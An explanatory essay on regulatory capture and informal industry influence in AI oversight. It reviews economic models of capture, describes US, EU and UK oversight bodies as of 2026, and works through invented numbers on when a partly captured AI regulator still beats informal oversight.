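# Regulatory Capture and Informal Industry Influence in AI Oversight

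## What regulatory capture is and who oversees AI today

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's interests. Scholars developed the idea in the twentieth century by studying the American agencies that regulated railways, airlines and broadcasting, and it has since become a standard objection to creating a dedicated AI regulator. A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have more money and technical knowledge than any agency is likely to have, so critics predict that a regulator would soon serve their interests.

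Companies influence policy even where no regulator exists. They call officials, hire lobbyists, give to campaigns, supply advisers and sign voluntary agreements. This is informal influence, meaning industry's effect on policy outside any regulator's procedure. The practical question is whether an AI regulator that industry can partly capture would serve the public better than oversight that industry shapes informally. Opponents of a regulator can reply that a captured agency could use its legal force against rivals of the companies that captured it. Which danger is larger depends on how much damage capture does in practice, and therefore on what counts as capture.

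### Influence and capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly steering regulation, in the text of the law or in its application, away from the public interest and toward its own. Under this definition, the industry must have acted with the intent to change policy, and the policy must have changed at the public's expense. A rule that benefits companies is not enough to show capture, because the benefit could come from coincidence, a regulator's mistake, or a side effect of sound regulation.

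A town health department might order restaurants to write down the temperature of every refrigerator each hour. The owners complain that nobody has the time and point out that a cheap electronic thermometer would log the temperature continuously, so the department rewrites the rule. The owners lobbied and saved money, and diners are at least as safe as before. This is influence, and a sensible department would want more of it. But if the same owners press the department, year after year, to announce its inspections a week ahead, and it gives way, kitchens will be clean on inspection day and go back to normal afterwards. The department has then been captured, even if the meetings looked exactly the same, because the change helps the owners at the diners' expense.

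Historians have sometimes blamed industry influence for decisions without good evidence. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to American broadcasters, which kept competitors off the air. Later writers commonly attributed the decision to the quiet influence of existing stations. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a closer look at the record found no sign of improper influence by the stations. The stations had little need for it, since listeners and equipment manufacturers also wanted the band left as it was.

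Carpenter and Moss concede that requiring proof of intent will miss some real capture, but they accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study of American AI policy by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, uses a looser test, which requires only that industry influence on policymakers lead to an outcome against the public interest. Reiss (2014) objects to calling any close relationship between regulator and industry "capture", because the word condemns in advance a closeness that can also bring benefits. The stricter definition avoids much of this problem, since a health department can listen to restaurant owners without being considered captured.

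### Strong, weak and corrosive capture

Carpenter and Moss distinguish between weak and strong capture. Capture is weak when industry influence reduces the public benefit of regulation but doesn't eliminate it. It is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation at all, or with an entirely new policy and agency.

Moss and Carpenter express this as an inequality. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs and C the loss that capture causes. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if B − K is at least η, the cutoff for choosing it over an alternative. Capture is strong when B − K − C falls below η. Suppose a rule has benefits of 100, costs of 40 and a cutoff of zero. Capture that destroys 50 is severe but still weak, because a net benefit of 10 remains. Capture that destroys 70 is strong. A small loss can therefore make capture strong when a rule's benefits barely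 exceed its costs, while a very valuable rule can still be worth having after a large loss.

For AI, η reflects the alternative to a regulator, which is voluntary commitments and informal oversight. The more these already benefit the public, the higher the cutoff and the less likely a partly captured regulator is to clear it.

Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, and say that credible evidence of it is hard to find. But their cases are mostly American agencies, and a demanding standard of proof will leave many suspicions unproved.

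Industry can push for more regulation or for less. In the older theory, established companies sought regulation because licences and quotas kept competitors out. In corrosive capture, companies get rules weakened, left unenforced or removed. Moss and Carpenter judge that this is now probably the more common form. Public argument about AI has mostly focused on the older kind, with large developers backing licences to shut out small ones, but the policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 mostly worried that industry would secure weak rules or none. The difference affects which remedy would work. Abolishing an agency removes the entry barriers it enforces, but it also gives companies that wanted weaker rules what they asked for.

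### The channels

The most familiar channel of influence is money, including campaign contributions, lobbying budgets, and user fees, which regulated firms pay to fund some regulators. Carpenter and Moss add that a company can threaten an agency with lawsuits or political retaliation, deterring officials who would otherwise act.

Jobs influence officials through the revolving door, the movement of people between government posts and the industry those posts oversee. An official who hopes for a company job has a reason to be agreeable, even if no one ever makes an offer.

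Influence through information is harder to see and probably matters more for AI. Regulators have to learn what a system can do, and von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* argues that companies hold almost all of this knowledge. They can overwhelm officials with technical material or share only what helps their case. But a regulator can depend on industry for information without being captured. Moss and Carpenter summarise a chapter in which the political scientist Nolan McCarty models a regulator that serves the public faithfully but needs specialised information from business. Its decisions still lean toward industry, and in some cases they are better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

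Industry can also influence officials through a shared outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak named cultural capture. Officials who identify with industry people, defer to their status, or know them well can come to see the industry's view of a problem as common sense, without anyone being dishonest. Under the stricter definition, this counts as capture only if companies set out to shape that outlook and the public was worse off as a result, which is very hard to prove.

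Each of these can also work indirectly, through universities, think tanks and the press. Wei and colleagues showed their interviewees a table of mechanisms and asked which mattered most in American AI policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and the management of information in 9. Neither donations nor the revolving door was among the six most common answers. The counts reflect what experts noticed, not how much each channel changed policy. They still suggest a difficulty for research on capture, because payments and job moves are much easier to count than conversations about what the problem is.

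### Who oversees frontier developers in December 2026

No US federal agency has the specific job of regulating frontier developers. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a testing centre. The centre's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, but no power to compel or punish anyone. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News (2026), in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

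The federal government also has a voluntary framework, which grew out of an executive order of June 2026. Developers may give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the tests measure hacking ability. In September, the heads of several developers also signed an accord with the president that promises internal controls and outside auditors. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The government does have general powers it can use against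 AI companies, and in June it used one of them, export control.

Binding rules written for these companies come from the states. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to state officials, and an Illinois law will soon require independent audits (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*).

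The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Act provides for demands for information, model evaluations, and fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models with the developers' cooperation but has no statutory power to demand access or block a release.

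A formal agency is a body with powers, staff, budget and procedures set by statute, whose decisions people can challenge in court. Of the bodies above that work full-time on frontier AI, only the AI Office comes close to meeting this definition, and it lacks the separate legal standing of an independent agency.

### Why capture is hard to measure

Carpenter and Moss argue that anyone who alleges capture should provide an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, evidence that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interests, and evidence that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of that shift. Almost nobody provides all three, and the American case that comes closest, in their view, is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct agency that controlled entry to the airline business. Even there, they find proof of the airlines'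 role elusive.

Regulatory capture is hard to identify partly because people disagree about what the public interest is. When Wei and colleagues asked in 17 interviews what AI regulation should achieve, they collected 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. In ProMarket, Carpenter proposes treating the purposes that legislators wrote into statute as the public interest and looking for departures from them. This works tolerably for an agency with a founding law, but it offers little help with American federal policy on frontier AI, where Congress has passed no such law.

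Wei and colleagues chose interviews because most information about industry influence is not public. They approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so their evidence comes from observers. Documents can also be misleading. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that the commission would come to share the railways' view. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture, though it shows only that one well-placed lawyer expected it.

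This secrecy hides informal influence more than it hides influence over a regulator. An agency that keeps a public record and issues written decisions leaves evidence that critics can examine, while a private call to an official may leave none. A researcher who only counted known cases would therefore find more industry influence where there is a regulator, even if the true amounts were equal.

The last obstacle is that no country has a large AI industry that stays out of politics, so there is no untouched case for comparison. Governments also tend to create regulators where an industry is already dangerous or powerful, so strong industries and formal agencies will appear together whether or not having an agency makes capture more likely. The economist Roger Noll warned of a related problem, that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

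Different kinds of evidence avoid different parts of this problem. A formal model shows what follows from its assumptions, but not how often they hold. Comparisons of sectors or countries with and without a regulator address the question most directly, but those sectors and countries also differ in many other ways. Experiments on inspectors or lobbying can isolate a cause, though usually in a narrow setting far from AI. Most statistical studies of officials' careers, user fees or disclosure rules examine one channel of influence within existing agencies. The better ones use a natural experiment, in which an outside event or rule divides similar cases into groups almost as a trial would.

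Case histories are the best source on intent, because investigators can recover memos and testimony. But they over-represent agencies that failed, because people rarely commission inquiries when no disaster has occurred. The record of AI policy up to December 2026 is the most direct evidence, but also the most limited. It can show that a company asked for something and a government then did it, but rarely whether the government would have done it anyway.

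## Economic models of industry influence

Economists who study industry influence ask what each side stands to gain from a decision and how much it would have to spend to change that decision. Their models show when influence is cheap and whether creating an agency makes it cheaper, but they leave out most of what happens in a ministry or a congressional office.

### Concentrated gains and spread-out costs

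In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and gain the most from it. He treated regulation as something companies buy from politicians. Only the state can tax, forbid and compel, and an industry can profit if the state uses those powers to pay subsidies, shut out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices.

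A few companies can block a rule that benefits far more voters, because each company has more at stake than each voter. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI developers $40 million a year each and save 100 million people $3 a year each. The rule is worth having, since it would save $300 million a year and cost $200 million. Each developer would willingly spend several million dollars to stop it, but hardly anyone would give up an evening to study a rule that saves them $3. The five companies can also share the cost of a lobbyist, while most of the 100 million people will leave the campaigning to others.

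Elections do little to correct this, because people vote rarely and on many issues at once. Stigler pointed out that a politician who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies, while the people who would have paid a little for each favour aren't grateful enough to put the politician in office. His main example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. He argued that refiners preferred the quota because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner.

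In Stigler's theory, industry influence doesn't require an agency. Companies deal with political parties, which need votes and money, and a legislature or a president can grant a quota or an exemption as well as a commission can. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, count it as a weakness that he barely separates legislators from agency officials. His approach is still useful for the choice facing AI policy, because a theory that treats the two alike gives no reason to expect less influence where there is no agency.

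In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. He expects the largest technology companies to shape both statutes and agency rules, and he concludes that lawmakers should rarely write laws for particular technologies. That advice makes sense if companies mainly want rules that burden their rivals, but it would also suit the developers in the example above, who want no rule.

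Stigler mostly described a contest with one winner. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned the idea into a formal model and found that officials rarely give one group everything. His official chooses policy to maximise a majority, M:

M = n × f − (N − n) × h

Here N is the number of potential voters and n is the number who benefit from the policy. f is the probability that a beneficiary supports the official, and h is the probability that anyone else opposes the official. Larger favours raise both probabilities, but each extra dollar adds less support and more opposition than the last.

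The official could relax the $200 million safety rule in steps, each worth $50 million to the developers. The first step would bring in campaign money worth 90,000 votes and lose 20,000 votes. The second would gain 60,000 and lose 40,000. A third would gain 40,000 and lose 70,000, so the official would stop after two steps, giving the developers half of what they wanted. Peltzman concluded that a cartel run by the government earns its members less than a well-organised private one would. He also expected regulation to lean toward producers in slumps and consumers in booms.

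The variable h matters most for comparing formal and informal oversight. People can't punish a favour they never hear about, so an official loses few votes by making a concession in a private phone call. Requiring an agency to publish its proposals raises h, at least if people read them. But an agency that can issue licences also has something valuable to offer firms, and Stigler predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry.

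The evidence for Stigler's theory is weaker than its fame suggests. Stigler studied the weight limits that 48 American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, and where trucks took less business from the railways because railway journeys were long. Texas and Louisiana capped loads at 7,000 pounds for trucks serving two or more railway stations and at 14,000 for trucks serving only one. But Carrigan and Coglianese note that thinly populated states would have both longer railway journeys and fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger, so sensible policy could produce the same general pattern. They add that the theory fits poorly with the deregulation of American airlines, trucking and natural gas from the late 1970s. Stigler's work is more useful for explaining why companies keep trying to influence regulation than for estimating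 how often they succeed.

### Paying an official to hide the truth

Peltzman's model assumes that the regulator knows everything relevant about the industry, which AI regulators won't. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; final version 1991) models regulation under incomplete information. Its three parties are a monopoly company, an agency that investigates it, and a Congress that sets the terms for both.

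The company's costs are inherently either low or high, and only the company knows which. Congress reimburses the costs and pays a fee on top, so a low-cost company can profit by posing as a high-cost one and working less hard. This profit, Φ, is the company's stake in Congress not knowing its true costs. The agency investigates, and with probability p it finds proof of those costs. Its official can't forge proof but can hide it and report that the search failed, so a low-cost company has a reason to pay the official to do so. The same structure would fit a developer that knows its model has a dangerous ability and would lose money if a government tester reported it.

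Hidden payments are inefficient. To give the official something worth $1, the company has to spend 1 + λ dollars, where λ covers the legal risk and the fact that favours are worth less to the official than cash. A company that will spend at most Φ can therefore offer the official at most Φ / (1 + λ). Let s₁ be the official's pay for reporting proof and s₀ the pay for reporting nothing. The official stays honest if

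s₁ − s₀ ≥ Φ / (1 + λ)

With a stake of $12 million and λ equal to 1, the reward for honesty has to be at least $6 million. If stricter laws raise λ to 5, $2 million is enough. If λ stays at 1 and the stake falls to $3 million, the minimum reward is $1.5 million.

Few governments could pay a civil servant even the smallest of these sums, although promotion and reputation can supply part of the reward. In practice, this makes the right-hand side of the condition more important. Congress can raise λ by punishing secret payments and making them harder to arrange. These measures are difficult to apply to the influence that worries Laffont and Tirole most, which includes the hope of an industry job, friendships, and a company's willingness not to criticise the agency in public. Much of this influence is legal. They also warn that restrictions on later employment are costly, because industry competes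 hard for people with management skills.

Congress can also reduce what the company stands to gain from influencing the official. In the model, it does so by moving closer to full reimbursement of the company's costs, which leaves less to gain from posing as a high-cost company but also less reason to cut costs. The last option is to reduce the official's discretion, which Laffont and Tirole measure by how much the decision depends on the official's report. If the report doesn't affect the decision, the company gains nothing by influencing the official. A flat ban has this effect, but it also ignores whatever the investigators learned.

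In the model's solution, nobody pays a bribe because Congress has made bribery pointless. The public is still worse off, because this requires extra pay for officials and weaker incentives. A researcher who counted only corrupt deals would find none and miss these harms.

Lobbying by other groups doesn't necessarily offset industry influence. Laffont and Tirole consider a polluting factory whose neighbours want it to produce less. The company wants Congress to stay uninformed so that it can keep its profit, and the neighbours want the same because an uninformed Congress settles for lower output, so the two pressures add up. Groups that bring new information can have a different effect. In a companion paper, *Regulatory Institutions*, Laffont and Tirole model hearings at which watchdog groups can change the proposal of a regulator who sides with industry.

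They don't compare a corruptible agency with having no agency, but their equations make the comparison possible. Without an agency, p is zero, and Congress always has to leave the full stake with a low-cost company. With an agency, Congress pays the official Φ / (1 + λ) whenever proof turns up and leaves the company nothing. In the $12 million example, this saves taxpayers $6 million each time. An agency whose officials would take bribes is therefore better than no agency, before counting what it costs to run.

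This result assumes that Congress wants what is best for society, which Laffont and Tirole admit is an oversimplification. A legislature under the industry's influence could set the reward too low or cut the investigation budget, which determines p. Laffont and Tirole suggest that where nobody in the system is benevolent, it may be better to limit what regulators are allowed to do. Opponents of an AI agency could fairly use this point, although the same legislature would control AI policy if there were no agency.

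### Courts and regulators under pressure

Dickinson would leave most AI harms to the courts, which apply general law on fraud, contracts and injuries. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, ask when courts can do this job, given that powerful companies can subvert judges as well as regulators through bribery, intimidation, delay or overwhelming legal resources. They assume that judges and regulators cost the same to subvert. In their model, companies are less likely to subvert regulators because regulators can rely on smaller penalties, which companies gain less by escaping.

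Suppose a precaution costs a company $1 million and cuts the chance of an accident from 10 percent to 5 percent. If an inspector catches a missing precaution half the time, a $2 million fine is enough to enforce it. A court acts only after an accident. If it penalises only companies that skipped the precaution, the penalty has to be $10 million, because skipping it leads to an accident one time in ten. If it makes companies pay for every accident, the penalty has to be $20 million, because the precaution lowers the risk by only five percentage points.

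Now suppose the company can escape any penalty by spending $5 million. The threat of a lawsuit for carelessness then costs it at most $500,000 on average, so it skips the precaution. It still complies with the inspector, because escaping the $2 million fine would cost more than the fine itself. If subversion costs only $1 million, no penalty works, and the government does best to leave the industry alone, since rules would only add the expense of subverting them. Once subversion costs more than $10 million, courts become effective, and unlike inspectors they don't force precautions on companies that don't need them.

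Glaeser and Shleifer argue that the United States turned from courts to agencies between 1887 and 1917 because companies had more reason to subvert judges as they grew. Controlling larger companies required larger penalties, but subverting a judge cost no more than before. By one estimate they cite, families of workers killed in industrial accidents received eight months' pay on average, and about 40 percent received nothing.

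The case for a regulator also depends on company size. If the company in the example were ten times as large, the precaution would cost $10 million and the inspector's fine would have to be $20 million, so the company would gain by spending $5 million to escape it. The model therefore favours regulators over courts for large companies, but neither above a certain size. Frontier developers could be above or below that size, depending on how well officials resist pressure. Glaeser and Shleifer propose making subversion more expensive, for example through a professional civil service, or reducing the size of companies.

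They describe a regulator that was too easy to subvert. Russia set up an anti-monopoly commission in 1992, but it could not stand up to the big enterprises. Instead it listed small firms, such as bakeries, that might one day abuse a local monopoly, and their owners often paid bribes to get off the lists.

The model also assumes that inspectors can recognise a missing precaution, which is easier with a guard rail than with a safety test for an AI model. Regulation is also worthwhile only if accidents do enough damage, which in the example means more than about $27 million per accident if a quarter of companies gain nothing from the precaution. Many people worry about far worse AI accidents, which strengthens the case for rules, provided that someone knows which precautions work.

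*Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* objects to this kind of comparison, arguing that the features of an institution, such as whether rivals can contest its decisions, matter more than whether it is a court or an agency. Governments can also combine regulation with lawsuits, an option that Glaeser and Shleifer add in their published version of 2003. Their model has no separate option for voluntary agreements, on which American policy relies. An agreement without penalties leaves a company no punishment to avoid, so in this model it has the same effect as doing nothing, unless customers or courts punish companies that break their word.

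### Influence without payment

In all these models, companies use money, favours or threats to change an official's behaviour. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) note in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that capture often works through control of the agenda and gaps in expertise, without corruption. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls it information capture when companies gain control by managing what officials have to read and know.

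A company might run ten safety tests, fail two, and send the regulator only the eight it passed. Or it might include all ten in 20,000 pages of technical records. An honest official approves the model either way. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, the company has lowered p, the probability that the agency learns the truth. Bonuses for honest reporting, gift bans and cooling-off periods would not help, because the official has nothing to hide. A legal duty to hand over complete results would help with the missing tests, but only the agency's own staff and equipment would help it find the failures in the 20,000 pages.

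A company can give selective information to anyone, and legislators are easier to mislead than specialists. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency has a role because Congress lacks the time, resources and expertise to investigate for itself. Without the agency, legislators would rely on what companies and their critics chose to tell them.

Cultural capture, in which officials come to share the industry's view of a problem, may affect agencies more than legislatures. An agency's staff deal with the same few companies for years, often have training similar to that of the companies' employees, and may admit that the companies' engineers know more. A legislator who meets an AI executive twice a year has less opportunity to absorb the executive's outlook. Courts are also exposed. Glaeser and Shleifer cite the political scientists Duane Lockard and Walter Murphy, who claim that American judges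 in the late nineteenth century supported corporations because of a campaign to "educate" them about the sacredness of private property. Ethics laws don't reach an official who sincerely agrees with the industry, and disclosing the official's meetings would reveal nothing improper. Recruiting from several professions and giving critics regular access are more plausible remedies because they change whom officials listen to.

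An agency is therefore likely to reduce dependence on company information, but it may also increase the pull of a shared outlook. None of the models here shows which effect is larger.

### Predictions for funding, job rules and disclosure

The original models don't directly cover user fees or cooling-off periods, so the predictions below extend their logic. For example, a user fee should influence an agency only if companies can make the money depend on the agency's decisions, which they can't do if the law fixes the fee in advance.

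| Safeguard | If influence works through payments and votes | If it works through information and outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Industry fees soften decisions where companies can reduce the money or choose their regulator. Fixed fees do little harm. | The source of the money matters less than whether it pays for the agency's own testing and experts. |
| Job rules | Officials go easy on possible future employers. Cooling-off periods reduce this but put off some skilled recruits. | Rules on leaving change little. Officials hired from industry bring its outlook with them. |
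| Disclosure | Publishing contacts makes favours riskier and voters better informed, especially where organised critics read the records. | Publishing meetings changes little. Complete test results help if the agency can analyse them, and extra paperwork can bury it. |

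## The argument that a regulator open to capture is still the better choice

In the economic models, no institution is immune to industry influence. Supporters of an AI regulator base their main reply to the capture objection on this point, arguing that even a partly captured regulator would serve the public better than informal arrangements.

### Comparing real institutions

The reply uses comparative institutional analysis, which judges an institution against its real alternatives, which also have flaws. The economist Harold Demsetz made the best-known case for this method in *Information and Efficiency* (1969). Kenneth Arrow had argued that free markets invest too little in research and that governments should therefore fund more of it. Demsetz objected that Arrow had found a flaw in markets without asking whether real governments would do better. He called this the nirvana approach because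 it compares an existing arrangement with a perfect one.

Dickinson uses Demsetz's point to criticize AI legislation, which he thinks lawmakers propose as if nobody would capture or misuse it. Opponents of a regulator can make the same mistake about the status quo. Dickinson concludes that the choice is between the status quo and "whatever Google might wish the law to be", but that comparison is fair only if Google has little influence over the status quo.

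In *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994), the legal scholar Neil Komesar applied the method to choices among markets, courts and the political process. He judged each by who takes part, which depends on what people stand to gain and how hard it is for them to take part. He also argued that institutions tend to get worse together. An issue too technical for legislators will usually confuse judges and customers as well, so showing that one institution handles it badly doesn't show that another would do better.

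Dickinson cites Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) for three features that make the AI industry prone to capture: rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and concentrated resources. But these features would also help companies influence a senator or a president, which weakens a common argument against having an agency regulate AI.

There are other options besides an agency and private phone calls. Dickinson would rely on courts, while the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, prefers private standards bodies and insurers. *Regulatory Markets* (2026), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that private regulators compete for developers' business under government licences. A government office would still have to check those regulators and withdraw licences, and companies could try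 to capture it too. *AI Policy for Whom?* (2025), by Ericson, Carli and colleagues, responds to industry's power by calling for democratic control of the technology's infrastructure.

### The argument in four steps

The case for a regulator that companies could partly capture runs as follows:

1. Companies influence AI policy whether or not a dedicated regulator exists.
2. A formal agency keeps records, has duties set by statute and can be sued, and legislators can reform it. Private calls and voluntary agreements lack most of these features.
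3. Outsiders can therefore detect and correct influence over an agency more easily than informal influence.
4. The agency's benefits, after whatever capture remains, exceed its running costs by more than informal oversight would achieve.

Without the last step, the conclusion doesn't follow, because an agency captured in plain view could still do more damage than the informal influence that industry exerts in private.

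Opponents of regulation supply some of the best evidence that companies can influence policy even where no agency exists. Dickinson describes how a wealthy property developer funded a California ballot initiative on privacy in 2018. Legislators rushed through their own law to head it off, relying partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders, who softened the law. California had no privacy agency at the time. After it created one, companies commented on the agency's draft rules, paid for white papers and hired former officials. Yet Dickinson grants that the law meaningfully expanded users' rights, so on his account the public still benefited somewhat despite the industry's influence.

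American law gives outsiders several ways to challenge an agency. An agency that makes a binding rule generally has to publish a proposal, accept comments and explain its decision, and a court can strike down an arbitrary rule. Anyone can request the agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, which doesn't cover Congress or the president's closest advisers. Suppose a developer asks an agency to change a rule so that its next model is exempt from safety tests. Critics can file evidence against the change and sue if the agency ignores it. If the developer instead persuades a White House aide to leave the tests out of a voluntary accord, critics have no proposal to comment on or decision to challenge in court.

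Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency for AI and related technology markets. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call the White House's informal dealings with AI companies "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly complains that most safety efforts have been voluntary and industry-led, and that companies helped set testing standards at the American and British safety institutes. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

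The claim that agencies are easier to correct has weak points. Dickinson notes that rulemaking has become so slow and legally risky that agencies often turn to guidance documents and informal enforcement, which receive less scrutiny. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should generally presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce. If a company persuades a regulator not to enforce a rule, the result is therefore harder to challenge in court than a new rule against the company's rivals. This gap matters for AI because the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared weak or missing rules.

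Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big business has no need to capture the rules because it created them. If companies shaped the statute, records and lawsuits would only help ensure that the agency did what the companies wanted from the start. Legislators can amend a bad statute, but they are the people the companies persuaded. The argument for an agency therefore depends on who writes its founding law as well as on who later influences its staff.

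### A break-even example

An example with invented numbers shows how captured a regulator could be and still be the better choice. Suppose that informal pressure on AI companies, through voluntary agreements, press coverage and talks with officials, produces a net public benefit of 15 a year. An uncaptured agency would prevent harm worth 60 and cost 20 to run, for a net benefit of 40.

Let k be the degree of capture, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Capture removes a share k of the 60, because the agency enforces less. It also gives companies private gains that cost the public 30k, such as the higher prices they can charge when rules keep rivals out. The agency's net benefit is then:

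60 × (1 − k) − 20 − 30k = 40 − 90k

The agency beats informal pressure when 40 − 90k is greater than 15, that is, when k is below about 0.28. It beats doing nothing when k is below about 0.44. At k = 0.2, the agency produces 22 and is the best choice. At k = 0.35, it produces 8.5, which is better than doing nothing but worse than informal pressure. At k = 0.5, it makes the public worse off by 5.

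Moss and Carpenter's suspicion that strong capture is rare therefore doesn't prove the case for an AI regulator. Measured against no oversight at all, capture of 0.35 is weak, and the agency would still be a mistake. The table gives the threshold for other values of informal pressure:

| Net benefit of informal pressure | The agency is better when k is below |
|---|---|
| −10 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.44 |
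| 5 | 0.39 |
| 15 | 0.28 |
| 25 | 0.17 |
| 40 or more | no value of k |

Informal oversight could have a negative value if companies used private access to win subsidies or block useful laws. If that value were −10, an agency with k = 0.5 would be less harmful, though it would still harm the public on balance. Doing nothing might not be an option, because governments buy AI systems and control chip exports whether or not they regulate AI, and companies will lobby over those decisions.

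The threshold also depends on the form of capture. If companies weaken enforcement but erect no barriers to rivals, the 30k disappears and the threshold rises from 0.28 to about 0.42. An agency can therefore remain the better choice under more capture of this corrosive kind than of the kind that also shuts out competitors.

Nobody knows the value of k or of the baseline, and Komesar's point suggests that they are linked, because an industry powerful enough to capture half an agency's work would probably also get what it wants through private dealings. Estimating k from the history of captured agencies while assuming that informal oversight works as well as its supporters hope would bias the comparison against the agency. Assuming that informal pressure achieves nothing would bias it in the agency's favor.

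### Rules that shut out small rivals

Critics most often object that large developers want regulation because small ones can't afford it. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Fortune (2026) reports that he has repeated the charge, saying that Anthropic wants strict rules that only it can easily follow. Miller, in *Anthropic Armageddon*, expects the next breakthroughs to come from smaller developers and warns against letting a chief executive build a "protective moat".

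The R Street Institute bases its version on the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers welcomed the same laws because they removed legal competition for the day. In AI, safety advocates are the Baptists and large developers are the bootleggers. The advocates can be sincere, and the developers may share their concerns, but compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. The institute thinks large developers have a strong motive to seek such rules because competition is fierce. It says the technical lead has moved among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and that prices adjusted for quality have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023.

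The theory explains why a rule attracts support, but a rule that benefits large companies can still be worth having. The R Street Institute says that AI safety laws invite this kind of capture however large or small the risks are. Even if so, the size of the risks affects whether the capture is worth tolerating. Suppose the harm in the example were ten times as large, so that an uncaptured agency prevented 600 and informal pressure prevented 150. If the agency's running costs and the companies' private gains stayed the same, the agency would be the better choice as long as k stayed below about 0.68.

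A regulator's ability to exclude rivals also depends on its powers. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline industry, never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years, according to *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). An agency that inspects the largest developers but doesn't license anyone can't block entry in this way. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes requirements that rise with a system's capability, along with grants for academic and non-profit developers.

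These limits help only while they last, and companies will lobby over where the thresholds go. But having no regulator doesn't guarantee open competition either. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes business customers who complain that switching AI models is expensive. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* observed in 2023 that even challengers, not only market leaders, were asking the government to intervene.

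### False reassurance

A weak regulator can do harm if people trust its approval. Customers might stop asking questions, and legislators might consider the problem solved. Mehta, whose proposal borrows from banking regulation, acknowledges that its ratios and tiers could look rigorous and so give false assurance. Auditors can check a bank's balance sheet, but AI developers have no equivalent record of how capable or dangerous their models are.

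Weak rules can also make companies less careful. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses game theory to study a company that builds a general model and another that adapts it for a particular use. A badly designed minimum requirement can lower overall safety, because the first company invests less and relies on the safety work that the rules demand of the second. Better-designed rules can raise safety and leave both companies better off. The break-even formula leaves out the possibility that regulation lowers safety, because it assumes that the worst a fully captured agency can do is prevent no harm.

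Voluntary arrangements can also give false reassurance. An accord that company heads sign beside a president may seem as authoritative as a regulator's approval, though no one can fine a company for breaking it. The R Street Institute expects private certifiers to be more reliable because customers would leave those that gave poor assurance, and it names credit-rating agencies as a model. Before the 2008 financial crisis, those agencies gave top ratings to thousands of mortgage securities that later collapsed, and the banks selling the securities paid for the ratings.

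The R Street Institute also argues that public regulation crowds out private oversight. The break-even example already assumes the worst case, that the agency completely replaces informal pressure. If 10 of the original 15 survived alongside the agency, the threshold would rise from 0.28 to about 0.39.

### Agencies that outlast their use

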